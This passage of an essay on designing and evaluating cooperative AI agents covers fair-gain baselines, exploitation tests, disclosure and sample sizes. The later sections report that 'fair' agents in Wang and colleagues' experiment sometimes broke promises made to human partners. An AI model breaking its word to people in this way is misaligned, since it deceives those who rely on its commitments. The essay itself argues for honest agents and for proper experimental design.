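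The natural baseline for measuring how gains are shared is what each party could secure alone, which is 40 points here. In agreed rounds, two people each gain 11.5 points. With a fair agent, the student gains 31 and the agent loses 2, so the arrangement isn't mutually beneficial by Sugden's standard. The designer should also record how much of the work each party did, because people in the target game cared about their contribution even when no money depended on it.

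A choice with consequences measures people's willingness to play with an agent again better than a rating does, since participants may rate an agent highly to please the experimenter. The options should include another partner as well as working alone, because someone may accept a poor teammate to avoid working alone. People may also return to an agent because it is easy to exploit. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, students who knew that their partners were machines broke more promises to the cooperative agents than to the fair ones, yet later rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likable.

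**Resistance to exploitation.** The agent should face partners who always defect, partners who promise to cooperate and then don't, and people who know its strategy and can earn money by beating it. It passes if its owner earns at least about as much as constant defection would have earned. These tests should last many rounds, since a partner may need time to discover a weakness. They should also include accidental defections, because an agent can be hard to exploit and still be a bad partner. For example, a laboratory robot might never tidy again after a fire alarm keeps its colleague from tidying.

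**Disclosure.** The main results should come from people who know that the agent is a machine, as they usually will in everyday use. A second group that doesn't know can help find the cause of a problem. If the agent behaves identically in both groups but only the informed group defects, people are responding to the knowledge that it is a machine. If both groups defect, the fault is more likely in the agent's behaviour. Permanently hiding that the agent is a machine would be a poor remedy, because Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't tell whether a partner is human may begin to exploit other people too.

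The designer also needs enough participants. Suppose people cooperate with one another 50 per cent of the time and with the agent 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent level, an experiment with one choice per person needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

people with each kind of partner. The experiments in *Algorithm exploitation* had about 100. A designer who wants to claim that people treat the agent as they treat one another should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough.

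### Should an agent break promises as people do?

The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, senior author of *Algorithm exploitation*, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". This risk is a good reason to give an agent a reciprocity term.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents succeeded partly because they sometimes broke their promises, as people do. Students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and less with agents that broke none or many. But this is only a correlation across agents with three different sets of instructions. Most of the agents that never broke a promise were the cooperative ones, which also had different goals from the fair agents.

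The agents met a new student in every round, so an agent that broke its word was punishing someone who had done nothing to it, which is not reciprocity in the usual sense. Experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of the fair agents' broken promises to fear of being let down or dislike of unequal payoffs. By the same calculation as above, about 4 per cent of agreements with a fair agent would leave a student who kept their word with 10 points while the agent got 80.

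An agent can protect itself without deceiving anyone. If it doubts its partner, it can decline to make a promise. If it will meet the same partner again, it can warn that it will stop cooperating if the partner defects, and then do so. Rewards and punishments offer another approach, since they also work with partners whom people assume to be machines (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025, *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*).

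A designer could test whether broken promises are needed by randomly assigning people in one place to one of two versions of a fair agent. Both versions could defect, but one would have to keep its promises. If people cooperated equally with both, the broken promises would have served no purpose. If they cooperated more with the version that could break its word, the designer would still have good reason to choose the honest one, because people who rely on an agent's promises need to know it will keep them.
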